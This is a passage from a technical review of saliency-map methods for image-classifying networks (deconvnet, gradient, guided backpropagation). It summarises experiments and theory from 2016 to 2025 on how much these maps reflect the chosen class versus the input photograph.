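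This shows that noise removes information effectively, but it only partly answers the objection. With random colours, the score also fell faster in the run that began with the least relevant squares, which suggests that some of the damage comes from the noise itself. The comparison used only LRP heat maps, which leaves uncertain whether the deconvnet would still beat the gradient with a different replacement.

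Region perturbation also can't show whether a map is specific to the class, because every map in the experiment was for the predicted class. As with the occlusion test, a method that only marked the strongest edges might do well, and a random ranking is a weak baseline.

### Eight backward passes

Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to know which parts of the backward pass make a picture sharp. They combined four rules for ReLUs with two rules for max pooling. The pooling rules either use the switches or send each value to the centre of its window, wherever the maximum was. The table lists what each of the eight combinations takes from the forward pass, which is its forward record:

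| Rule at each ReLU | With switches | Unpooling to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mask and backward ReLU (guided backpropagation) | Switches and masks | Masks |
| Backward ReLU only (deconvnet) | Switches | Nothing |
| Forward mask only (gradient) | Switches and masks | Masks |
| Neither: the signal passes unchanged | Switches | Nothing |

They applied all eight to a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. (Their text names AlexNet as the network, but the figure caption names VGG-16.) The gradient produced a fuzzy map and the deconvnet recovered the edges of objects, which agrees with the earlier studies. From the eight pictures, they ranked the causes of sharpness:

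1. **Backward ReLU.** Only the four pictures that used it had clear edges. Adding it to the gradient, which gives guided backpropagation, was enough to produce them.
2. **Forward masks.** Guided backpropagation was much sharper than the deconvnet.
3. **Switches.** They made the pictures only slightly clearer. Guided backpropagation without switches was arguably crisper than the deconvnet with them.

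The backward ReLU can sharpen an edge by removing negative signals that would partly cancel it. Suppose two lower-layer units respond to the same edge, and each adds the pattern (−1, 1) to the picture, multiplied by the signal it receives. If the signals are 2 and −1.5, the gradient adds both contributions and gives a faint edge, (−0.5, 0.5). The backward ReLU sets the −1.5 to zero, which leaves a strong edge, (−2, 2).

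Switches rank last only because masks can replace them, as they did in the Freiburg group's network without pooling.

The ranking is a judgement by eye, like the earlier ones, although the paper comes with a larger set of examples. The deconvnet's pictures were also less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus had published. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected the difference came from Zeiler and Fergus's modified version of AlexNet, but they could not get a copy to check. The gap between the deconvnet and guided backpropagation was widest for deep layers and deeper networks.

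### Changing the unit and keeping the photograph

A deconvnet projection depends on the unit where the backward pass starts and on the forward record. Zeiler and Fergus varied both together, because they chose photographs that strongly excited each unit. A dog's face in a projection could therefore be there because the unit selected it or because the photograph, and thus its forward record, contains one.

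To separate the two, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran AlexNet once on a photograph of a house and kept the forward record fixed. They then started the backward pass from:

- the most active unit;
- another unit, chosen at random from those that gave a non-blank picture;
- a random mixture of all the units, with no negative values.

They did this for the last pooling layer and for the class scores, using the deconvnet, the gradient and guided backpropagation. The pictures barely differed, especially those that started from the class scores, where a picture for the most active class looked much like one for a class chosen at random.

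The five-pixel network from the description of the 2013 algorithm illustrates how this can happen. On the image (1, 3, 0, 2, 1), its unit's projection was −4, 8, −4, 0, 0, or −1, 2, −1, 0, 0 before scaling by the activation. A different unit covering the same pixels, with a weight of 1 for the first value from filter A, 2 for the first value from filter B, and 0 for the others, has a projection of −2, 3, −1, 0, 0 before scaling. Both projections show a bright pixel between two darker ones because the switches place the two edges at the same positions. The units' weights set only the strength of each edge, and a mixture of the two units would look similar too.

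In a real network, the choice of unit also provides only a small part of the information in the picture. A class is one of 1,000 possible starting points, while AlexNet's first pooling layer alone records about 70,000 switches (27 × 27 × 96).

This result weakens the case for reading a projection as a picture of what its unit detects. The nine photographs in one of Zeiler and Fergus's grids have something in common because they all strongly activate the same unit. If each projection mostly redraws the edges of its own photograph, the nine projections will share that common feature even if the backward pass adds nothing specific to the unit.

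The problem is less severe for intermediate layers. In the grid where the projections show grass, the photographs had little else in common, so redrawing every edge equally would not have singled out the background. That feature map was in a convolutional layer, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found the least change for the class scores, which come later in the network. They also did not measure similarity numerically, and they scaled each picture to its own range of values, which hides differences in overall strength. Later experiments found more sensitivity to the chosen class in the gradient.

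Activation maximisation avoids the problem because it starts from random noise instead of a photograph that already activates the unit, and because the record from its forward pass changes as the image develops.

### Class selectivity in numbers

Two other studies from 2016 measured how well people or programs can tell from a map which class it represents.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. A program computes a map for an object known to be in a photograph and takes the map's highest point. If the point lies on the object, it counts as a hit. The harder version uses photographs with at least one other type of object, and the object to be found covers less than a quarter of the image. The networks were CNN-S (an improved AlexNet), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, a deeper network. These are the hit rates on difficult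 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with boxes drawn around the objects:

| Method | CNN-S | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the image centre | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 59.8% | 56.8% | 61.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 45.9% | 52.8% | 49.4% |

Zhang and colleagues label the last method "Deconv", but they used guided backpropagation, the improved version from *Striving for Simplicity*, so the figures are not evidence about the original deconvnet. For CNN-S, guided backpropagation was only 3.3 points better than pointing at the centre. The gradient's higher rates suggest that the point it selects depends at least partly on the class, although one point can count as a hit for two classes if their boxes overlap.

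They also extracted more class information by computing a second map for each class, from a unit with the signs of the class's weights reversed, and subtracting one map from the other. With guided backpropagation on GoogLeNet, this raised the hit rate from 49.4% to 67.7%. The original map therefore did contain information about the class, but a pattern common to both maps obscured it. Subtraction can't improve gradient maps that show absolute values, because the two maps are identical.

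*Grad-CAM* (2016), which proposed a different way of mapping class evidence, included the original deconvnet in a test with human judges. The test used photographs with exactly two types of object. Forty-three online workers saw a map for one of the two and had to say which object it showed. They were right for 53.33% of the deconvnet maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps. The test covered 90 combinations of image and class, so the difference amounts to about eight of them and could be chance. If the workers had only two options, guessing would give 50%. Both results are close to that, which supports Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that a map started from a class score shows little about which class it was.

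### Localisation from the receptive field alone

A projection from an intermediate layer usually fills only part of the image and fades towards its edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the projection's extent depends on the network's architecture, although it can look as if the unit has located something. A unit in the last pooling layer has a smaller receptive field than a class score, so its projection is smaller.

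They tested this with a backward pass that used no record of the forward pass, and then replaced the trained filters with random ones. The result still faded towards the edges, although it could not have located anything in the photograph. When they raised the pixel values to the power of 0.1, which makes weak values more visible, they saw a much larger receptive field, whose outer parts had been present but faint.

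The fading occurs because more paths lead from the unit to the central pixels than to the outer ones. Take three layers with filters of width 3, and let every weight be 1. The number of paths from one top unit to each of the seven pixels below it is

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

The outermost pixels therefore get one seventh (14%) of the central value. Raising the values to the power of 0.1 increases this to 82%, which makes the whole field visible.

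Any unit at that position would thus produce a projection with a bright patch in the middle. In Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test, covering the region shown in the projection reduced the feature map's activity. The architecture explains part of this agreement between the projection and the test, because a unit can respond only to its receptive field and the projection is brightest near the middle of that field.

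For class scores, whose receptive field is the whole image, the gradient and guided backpropagation emphasised foreground objects, such as people's faces, while the deconvnet's response was nearly uniform. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that picking out the foreground requires forward masks as well as switches. This also explains how Simonyan and colleagues could use gradient maps of class scores to find objects, even though the maps barely changed with the class. The masks and switches pick out whatever object the network has detected, and most photographs in such experiments have one main object.

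### What the forward record contains

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much the forward record reveals about an image by training other networks to reconstruct it. They adapted a method by Dosovitskiy and Brox, in which an inverse network learns to turn a classifier's output back into the original image. Their versions also received the switches, the forward masks or both. On images kept out of training, the squared-error measure of the reconstruction was:

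- 15% lower with masks and switches than with switches alone;
- 46% lower with masks and switches than with masks alone;
- 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone.

If the error with masks alone is 100, it is about 64 with switches alone and 54 with both. Switches therefore reveal more about the image than masks do, even though masks rank higher for sharpness. The two results are compatible because an inverse network learns to use whatever information it gets, while the deconvnet's rules are fixed and may use the same information badly. A sharp picture may also be an inaccurate reconstruction.

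Switches and masks do not store how strongly a unit responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the forward record with the phase in a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which fixes the position of its crests. Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognisable. Combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another gives a picture that mostly resembles the second.

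In the analogy, the starting unit affects the strengths, which correspond to the amplitudes. The forward record keeps the positions, and the backward ReLU sets the sign. Reversing a wave's sign in a Fourier transform shifts its phase by half a cycle, which swaps its light and dark stripes. A negative signal in a backward pass similarly draws a filter with its light and dark parts swapped. The backward ReLU prevents this at every rectified unit by removing negative signals, so that the signal, like the unit's output, is never negative.

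To illustrate the comparison, they started the deconvnet and guided backpropagation from random positive values. The results resembled the picture with random amplitudes, and the outlines of the photograph were visible in both. The comparison is an analogy rather than a derivation, and it does not predict how much a projection should change from one unit to another. It does explain the result of the selectivity test, because random strengths are enough to produce a recognisable picture.

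### Finding the foreground object

The last experiment tested whether the maps could separate an object from its background. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-made masks of the foreground object. The photographs covered 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 that the networks had learned to classify.

For each photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi started from the most active class and kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. They gave this map to GrabCut, an algorithm that takes a rough guess at where the object is and refines it using the colours in the image. Simonyan and colleagues had used GrabCut in the same way with gradient maps. As a baseline, Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the map with a blob that was brightest in the middle and the same for every photograph.

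They scored the results by overlap and per-pixel accuracy. Overlap is the area common to the predicted and true masks, divided by the area that either covers. Per-pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labelled as object or background.

| Map given to GrabCut | Overlap, AlexNet | Accuracy, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 | Accuracy, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07% | 82.82% | 56.33% | 82.45% |
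| Guided backpropagation | 55.57% | 82.31% | 56.25% | 83.29% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 75.85% | 48.16% | 76.52% |
| Fixed central blob | 46.27% | 78.97% | 46.27% | 78.97% |

The deconvnet was about 2 points better than the blob on overlap but about 2 to 3 points worse on accuracy. Overall, the deconvnet's maps, which are computed from the photograph, were no more useful than assuming the object is in the middle.

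Overlap and accuracy can disagree because they treat large masks differently. Suppose an object covers 30 of 100 pixels. A small mask of 14 pixels, all on the object, has an overlap of 14/30 = 47% and an accuracy of 84%. A large mask of 60 pixels that includes the whole object has a higher overlap, 30/60 = 50%, but a lower accuracy, 70%. The deconvnet's results are consistent with masks that are too large. Such masks are plausible given its nearly uniform response, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

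The gradient and guided backpropagation scored close to a method by Guillaumin and colleagues, who had created the dataset. That method scored 57.3% on overlap and 84.4% on accuracy, and it used bounding boxes for 60,000 training images. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps needed only the classifiers, plus 98 segmented images for choosing settings.

The gradient succeeded here, although the deconvnet did better in region perturbation with 9-pixel squares. The results can differ because a region can matter to a classifier without being part of the object. Samek and colleagues give the example of water behind a boat, which a heat map may rightly mark but a segmentation mask must leave out. Random squares also do a lot of damage wherever there are strong edges, and the deconvnet draws edges across the whole image, so it could do reasonably well in region perturbation without separating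 the object from the background.

Guided backpropagation produced much crisper maps than the gradient, but its segmentations were slightly worse on AlexNet and about equal on VGG-16. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map that covers the whole object, because a map that follows only the outlines can leave holes in the middle.

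## Two theoretical accounts of what the pictures show (2017 to 2018)

By 2016, experiments had found that deconvnet and guided pictures depend heavily on the photograph and little on the chosen class, but no theory explained why. Two groups then studied networks simple enough to analyse by hand. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, asked whether the methods give the right answer in a linear model. Nie and colleagues calculated what each method produces in a network with random weights.

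### Signals and distractors

A linear model has no ReLUs, and its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. In the example that Kindermans and colleagues use, the input has two parts. The signal varies with the quantity y that the model should report, and the distractor varies for unrelated reasons. With two pixels and a distractor of strength e, the input is

x = (y + e, e)

Here e could be the lighting, which brightens both pixels equally. The weights w = (1, −1) recover y exactly, because (y + e) − e = y.

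If y = 0.5 and e = 3, the pixels are 3.5 and 3. The signal is (0.5, 0) and the distractor is (3, 3). The second pixel carries no signal, and the model gives it a weight only to cancel the lighting.

The gradient is (1, −1) for every image. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient only at ReLUs, and this model has none, so their maps are also (1, −1), up to scale. All three methods mark the second pixel as strongly as the first.

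The direction of the weights depends mainly on the distractor. If the distractor were (e, 2e), the model would need the weights (1, −0.5). If instead the signal were (y, 0.5y) and the distractor stayed at (e, e), the weights would become (2, −2), which point in the same direction as before.

Kindermans and colleagues call w the filter, and they call the signal's direction, here (1, 0), the pattern. Among patches of equal strength, (1, −1) excites this unit most, but a rise in y changes only the first pixel. The patch that would excite a unit most can therefore differ from what the unit detects in real data.

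The gradient (1, −1) is correct as a derivative, since raising the second pixel by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. The example is therefore a problem for the gradient only when someone reads the gradient as a picture of the signal. It is a more serious problem for the deconvnet, because Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show the input pattern that caused an activation. The same applies to guided backpropagation, which has the same aim.

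The three maps would be right if the disturbance were random noise, independent and equally strong at every pixel. No choice of weights can cancel such noise, so the smallest weights that recover y point along the signal. How much the argument matters for real networks therefore depends on whether their units have to cancel structured distractors.

### Learning the patterns from data

The remedy is to measure how the inputs vary with a unit's output:

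a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

If y and e are uncorrelated, the first pixel's covariance with y is var(y) and the second pixel's is zero. The formula then gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

For each ReLU unit, Kindermans and colleagues estimate one pattern from the inputs that activate it and another from the rest, because the weights need to cancel distractors only when the unit is active. Their PatternNet method runs an ordinary gradient pass, with forward masks and no backward ReLU, but replaces each unit's weights with its pattern for active inputs. A second method, PatternAttribution, uses the product of weight and pattern to show how much each input contributes, which in the example is (1 · 1, −1 · 0) = (1, 0).

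To test the patterns on VGG-16, they subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and tried to predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the remainder contains no information about the output. The score is

ρ = 1 − the highest correlation that any linear prediction from the remainder achieves

In the two-pixel example, using the weights as the signal's direction gives an estimated signal of (y/2, −y/2). The remainder is (y/2 + e, y/2 + e), which still contains y. If y and e have equal variance, the remainder's correlation with y is 0.45 and ρ is 0.55. The correct pattern leaves (e, e), so its ρ is 1.

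They fitted the patterns on half of ImageNet's training images and the predictions on the other half, then measured ρ on the 50,000 validation images. The weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did little better than random directions. The learned patterns removed much more in every layer. This is good evidence that units in VGG-16 have to cancel structured distractors.

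The score has a loophole, because an estimate that treats the whole input as signal leaves no remainder. To cover this case, Kindermans and colleagues also made a heat map from each estimate and tested it by region perturbation, replacing 9 × 9 squares with their average colour. The heat maps from separate patterns for active and inactive cases reduced the classifier's confidence fastest, by a large margin. However, a single pattern per unit did worse than the weights despite having a better ρ, so the two tests rank the estimates somewhat differently.

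The two tests checked the assumption that a unit's signal points along its weights. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation both rely on this assumption when they pass a signal down through a layer. Neither test scored either method's pictures.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different problem with PatternNet. Computing a pattern in effect multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which turns every pattern towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the two-pixel example with equal variances, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their patterns point along (2, 1) and (1, 1), only 18° apart. Over many layers, this can make the maps of different units almost identical. To measure how far a layer's patterns share one direction, Sixt and colleagues compared the two largest singular values of its pattern matrix,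 and in almost all of VGG-16's layers the largest was more than six times the second.

PatternNet is therefore correct for a linear model, but in a deep one its pictures can stop depending on which unit is being visualised. Kindermans and colleagues present the pictures as a success because they recover a signal close to the original photograph, but this could equally mean that the pictures show the photograph rather than the unit.

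The linear model also can't explain why the three methods produce such different pictures, since it gives all of them the same map. Nie and colleagues make this objection and use a model with ReLUs instead.

### A network with random weights

Their network has an input image, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They call it a three-layer network because they count the input as a layer. All the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The network is untrained, so any recognisable structure in a map must come from the image and the backward rule.

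Let y_j be the image patch at position j, w_i the i-th filter, and V_ijk the weight that connects this filter's response at position j to class k. With the common form of the three ReLU rules, h(s) · g′(z), the map for class k is

s_k(x) = (1/Z_k) Σ_j Σ_i h(V_ijk) · g′(w_i · y_j) · (w_i placed at position j)

where Z_k only sets the overall strength. Every map is a weighted sum of filters, and the methods differ in the coefficients and in which filters they include:

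| Method | Coefficient | Filters in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | V, positive or negative | Those that respond positively to the patch |
| Deconvnet | max(0, V) | All |
| Guided backpropagation | max(0, V) | Those that respond positively to the patch |

### Why the guided map approaches the image

Take a single patch y and split each filter w into a part along y and a part at right angles to it. The length of the part along y is

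t = w · y / ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. A filter responds positively exactly when t > 0. With Gaussian weights, the two parts are independent, so selecting the filters with t > 0 doesn't favour any direction at right angles to y, and those parts average to zero. The parts along y do not, because only the positive ones remain. The average of max(0, t) for a Gaussian t is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. If filters that do not respond count as zero, the average filter is

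E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

This average points exactly along the patch. The forward mask selects the filters that happen to resemble the patch, and their sum reproduces it.

Guided backpropagation also multiplies each filter by max(0, V). These coefficients are never negative and are independent of the filters, so they change the length of the average but not its direction. If there are many filters, the map therefore gets a copy of the patch at each position, and the overlapping copies add up to the image:

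s_k(x) ≈ x, for every class k

The last step assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. If the lengths differ, dividing by ‖y‖ gives faint and strong patches the same weight, so the map is closer to the image with its local differences in strength evened out.

The gradient uses the same filters, but its coefficients are positive and negative equally often, so the copies of the patch cancel on average. The deconvnet has no negative coefficients, but it includes all the filters, which point towards and away from the patch equally often. Both averages are zero, and Nie and colleagues show that both maps are approximately Gaussian noise.

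Eight filters of length 1, spaced 45° apart, are enough to see the effect. For the patch (2, 1), four of them respond positively: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71).

| Sum | Method it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The four active filters, with coefficients of 1 | Guided backpropagation | (2.41, 1) |
| The four active filters, with coefficients 1, −1, 1, −1 | Gradient | (−0.41, 1) |
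| All eight filters, with coefficients of 1 | Deconvnet without pooling | (0, 0) |

The first result is only 4° from the patch's direction. With random filters, the last sum would be noise instead of exactly zero.

Keeping the error below ε takes at most roughly p/ε² filters, leaving out some other factors, where p is the number of weights in a filter. For filters of 3 × 3 × 3, p is 27, and Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 takes at most on the order of 1,000 filters. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit covers the whole image and has 150,528 weights for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, so the same formula gives about 15 million units for the same error. Recognisable pictures therefore depend on small filters as well as the backward ReLU.

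### How max pooling helps the deconvnet

If pooling follows the ReLU, a switch points to an inactive unit only when every unit in its window is inactive. The switches therefore exclude many of the inactive units that a forward mask would, and the deconvnet adds up mostly filters that respond positively to their patches, as guided backpropagation does.

Nie and colleagues give two reasons why the deconvnet still can't recover the image perfectly. A switch can point to an inactive unit, and an active unit can be left out because it is not the maximum in its pooling window. They suggest this may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures. But in a network with pooling, guided backpropagation uses the same switches, so it leaves out the same active units. In a network with one convolutional layer, the two methods therefore differ only at pooling windows with no active unit.

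If each unit were independently active half the time, one 2 × 2 window in 16 would have no active unit. The real share is probably higher because neighbouring units respond to overlapping patches and tend to be inactive together.

### Experiments on random networks

The experiments used a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 and a stride of 2. The main test image was a photograph of a tabby cat. As the theory predicts, the gradient produced noise, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, and the deconvnet did too once Nie and colleagues added max pooling.

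All three methods gave noise on a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. With the image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse guided backpropagation picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The formula requires about 14,700 filters of size 7 × 7 × 3 to get an error below 0.1, so the picture from 64 filters shows that an image can be recognisable with a much larger error.

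In a VGG-16 with random weights, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reproduced fine details of the photograph, so image recovery also happens in deep networks. Nie and colleagues extend the theory to such networks by arguing that the signals reaching the first convolutional layer are approximately independent Gaussian values with mean zero, in which case that layer would behave as it does in the small network. But the proof doesn't fully explain the deconvnet's result, because VGG-16 has no pooling between its first two convolutional layers, and without pooling there the deconvnet should produce noise.

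The weak point is an approximation in the proof that ignores how a single weight affects whether its unit is active. This effect is small for each weight, but it accumulates over many units. It is also why the active filters sum to the patch in the small network, so ignoring it in the higher layers removes the very effect the theory is about.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, raise a related objection in their analysis of guided backpropagation and similar methods. In a deep network, the backward signal at a hidden layer comes to resemble that layer's activations, so the two are not independent. They prove that a signal proportional to the activations brings the map at least as close to the image as a random signal does. The proof assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in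 length, which is nearly true of large random layers.

The same mechanism could explain the deconvnet's picture in the random VGG-16. If the signals are usually larger at active units, the backward ReLU passes more signal from those units than from inactive ones, even without a forward mask or pooling.

Zheng and colleagues also show that the weights need not be Gaussian, as long as they favour no direction. They compared Gaussian weights with two alternatives in VGG-16, measuring the cosine similarity between the map and the image. Weights drawn uniformly from a ring, which favours no direction, did about as well as Gaussian ones. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did significantly worse, because their distribution fills a square, which favours the corners.

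### How far the theory applies to trained networks

Trained filters are not random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers only part of the image. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and disappears from the map. Higher layers remove more patches, leaving an outline drawing of the photograph, similar to the output of a simple edge detector but with some of the background missing.

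Nie and colleagues use a separate argument to try to explain why the map doesn't depend on the class. They plotted the weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found very similar histograms. They conclude that all the units in this layer have almost the same map, so combining them differently for each class changes little. But similar histograms don't imply similar maps, since the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram and opposite effects. Two units are also a small sample from a layer of 4,096.

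The experiments are stronger evidence than this argument. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the two classes' maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

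They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the deconvnet and guided pictures stayed almost the same. This one example shows that those two kinds of picture can look the same when the predicted class is different. The alteration also changed some forward masks, so the example doesn't show whether the masks or the new class changed the gradient.

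In another experiment, they loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The guided picture lost more of the background as they loaded more trained convolutional layers, but loading the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference.

Zheng and colleagues found that, on ImageNet photographs, guided maps from a trained VGG-16 were much less similar to the image than maps from a VGG-16 with random weights. The trained weight vectors were further from being at right angles to each other and varied more in length, so they fit the theory's assumptions less well. Zheng and colleagues also compared maps that started at different layers and found that colour disappears in the lower layers and background in the higher ones.

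"Partial image recovery" therefore fairly describes deconvnet and guided pictures for class scores. Nie and colleagues go too far in claiming that the pictures are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, because the trained weights, which by their own account determine which patches survive, also determine those decisions. The pictures contain information about the network, but little about what distinguishes one class from another.

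The theory is also a weaker objection to deconvnet pictures of hidden units in lower and middle layers, which Zeiler and Fergus visualised, because the result depends on adding up many filters with positive coefficients. A class score combines thousands of units, but a second-layer unit may have only a few large positive weights. In the extreme case of a single positive weight, the deconvnet's picture is one first-layer filter, whatever the photograph.

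An experiment by Zheng and colleagues is consistent with this. They started guided maps from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive activations. The two maps differed clearly in their similarity to the image when started from the lower layers, but this difference disappeared in the higher layers. The experiment compared groups of units, so it doesn't directly show how selective a single unit's map is.

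### Does the gradient depend on the class?

Nie and colleagues agree with Mahendran and Vedaldi that deconvnet and guided pictures barely change with the class, but the two groups disagree about the gradient. Nie and colleagues found that it changes greatly, and they cite Mahendran and Vedaldi in support. Mahendran and Vedaldi, however, included the gradient among the methods whose results "barely differ", and wrote that choosing a class-specific unit can't determine which object the map selects.

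The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Mahendran and Vedaldi | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | VGG-16, with some pictures from ResNet-50 |
| Starting layer | Last pooling layer and class scores | Class scores |
| Starting points | The most active unit, a random unit and a positive mixture of all units | The highest class score and randomly chosen classes |
| Display | An S-shaped brightness curve, scaled to each picture's extreme values | Maps rescaled to a standard range of overall strength |
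| Comparison | By eye | By eye, and by distance over 10,000 photographs |

The starting layer can't explain the disagreement, because both groups tested class scores and Mahendran and Vedaldi found the least change with those. The choice of network might explain it, since AlexNet and VGG-16 differ in depth and filter size and neither group ran its class comparison on both.

The method of comparing maps probably matters too. Gradient maps are noisy, and two patterns of fine speckle can look alike while differing at nearly every pixel. If two maps of length 1 consist of independent noise, the distance between them is about 1.4, although a viewer may see the same grey texture in both. The random VGG-16's gradient maps for different classes were also far apart, even though the network had not learned any classes. A large distance therefore shows that the pixel values change with the class, but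 not that the map highlights evidence for the chosen class.

Dropping signs can also hide differences between maps. The maps (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) are as far apart as two maps of their length can be, but they look identical if the display uses absolute values.

The choice of starting points could hide a real difference. Gradients are linear, so the map of a mixture of classes is the same mixture of their maps. If two classes have the maps (4, 1) and (4, −1), an equal mixture has the map (4, 0). The first pixel dominates all three maps, so they would look alike in a picture, although the second pixel has opposite effects on the two classes. A positive mixture of all the classes keeps what their maps have in common and averages out much of the rest.

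Sixt and colleagues' measurements fall between the two positions. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they compared maps for the correct class and a random class using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that is 1 for identical images. In VGG-16, methods whose maps converge to one direction scored very close to 1. The other methods, which by their analysis include the gradient, scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so their maps differed clearly but still had a lot in common. This agrees with the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues, in which gradient maps beat pointing at the centre but still often missed the requested object.

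The most likely explanation is that the values in a gradient map depend on the class, but roughly where the large values appear depends much more on the forward masks and switches. The map would then look similar from one class to the next even if many individual values changed. Testing this would require making both comparisons with the same network and display, on photographs that contain objects from two classes.

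## Tests with random weights, retraining and known answers (2018 to 2026)

Most comparisons up to 2018 kept the network fixed and changed the unit or class. Researchers then began to keep the image and class fixed and replace the network's trained weights with random ones. A map that shows something the network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. Other researchers deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest and retrained the network, or made images in which they knew which objects mattered. Guided backpropagation fails some of these tests and does well on others. Several of the tests did not include the deconvnet.

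### Replacing the weights from the top down

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a map for a trained network, replace the top layer's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image. They then randomise the next layer down as well, continuing until no trained weights remain. In a second version, they randomise one layer and leave the others trained.

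They used three kinds of network:

- Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 blocks;
- a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST);
- a network with three fully connected layers, for the same two collections.

Four measures compare the map before and after:

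| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by strength |
| SSIM | Local patterns of light and dark |
| Correlation of edge histograms | The directions of edges in cells of 16 × 16 pixels |

All four measures are close to zero for unrelated maps. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, every average was within 0.002 of zero.

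Besides the gradient and guided backpropagation, the study covers Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values in the sum to zero. The resulting map is coarse, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

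| Map | Result of randomising from the top |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | No change, whichever layers are random |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change, whichever layers are random |

The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as for the two guided methods. It also matters whether the measure includes signs. For maps that multiply the gradient by the image, the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the photographed bird remained visible in the maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some measures separated the trained network from the random one even when their maps looked very similar.

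Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks do no better than chance on new images, and their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The guided maps also changed, but they still marked most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

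Guided maps can change when a network's weights are randomised. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. The bug may also have affected the 2018 study's most striking example, an X-ray for which a trained network and a completely random one gave almost the same guided map. The result for the upper layers does not depend on the bug, because Sixt and colleagues found in their own run that randomising VGG-16's last layer left the guided map unchanged.

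### Edges from an untrained filter

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that guided maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. To see how edges can appear without training, they studied a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions.

A single row of pixels is enough to show the mechanism. With the filter (−1, 1), the network adds up every rise in brightness:

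f = Σ max(0, x_(i+1) − x_i)

For the row 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, the differences are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so only the second and third units are active. Then f = (x₃ − x₂) + (x₄ − x₃) = x₄ − x₂, and the gradient is

0, −1, 0, 1, 0

It marks the two pixels where the brightness changes direction and gives zero to the pixel on the slope between them. In general, this network's gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In an even area these units all behave alike, so the gradient is constant there, and it changes where the pattern of active units changes.

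Every signal from the sum is 1, so the backward ReLU has no effect and guided backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient. The deconvnet instead passes the signal through all four units, active or not. The filter's contributions then cancel everywhere except at the two ends, so the map is −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 for every possible row of pixels.

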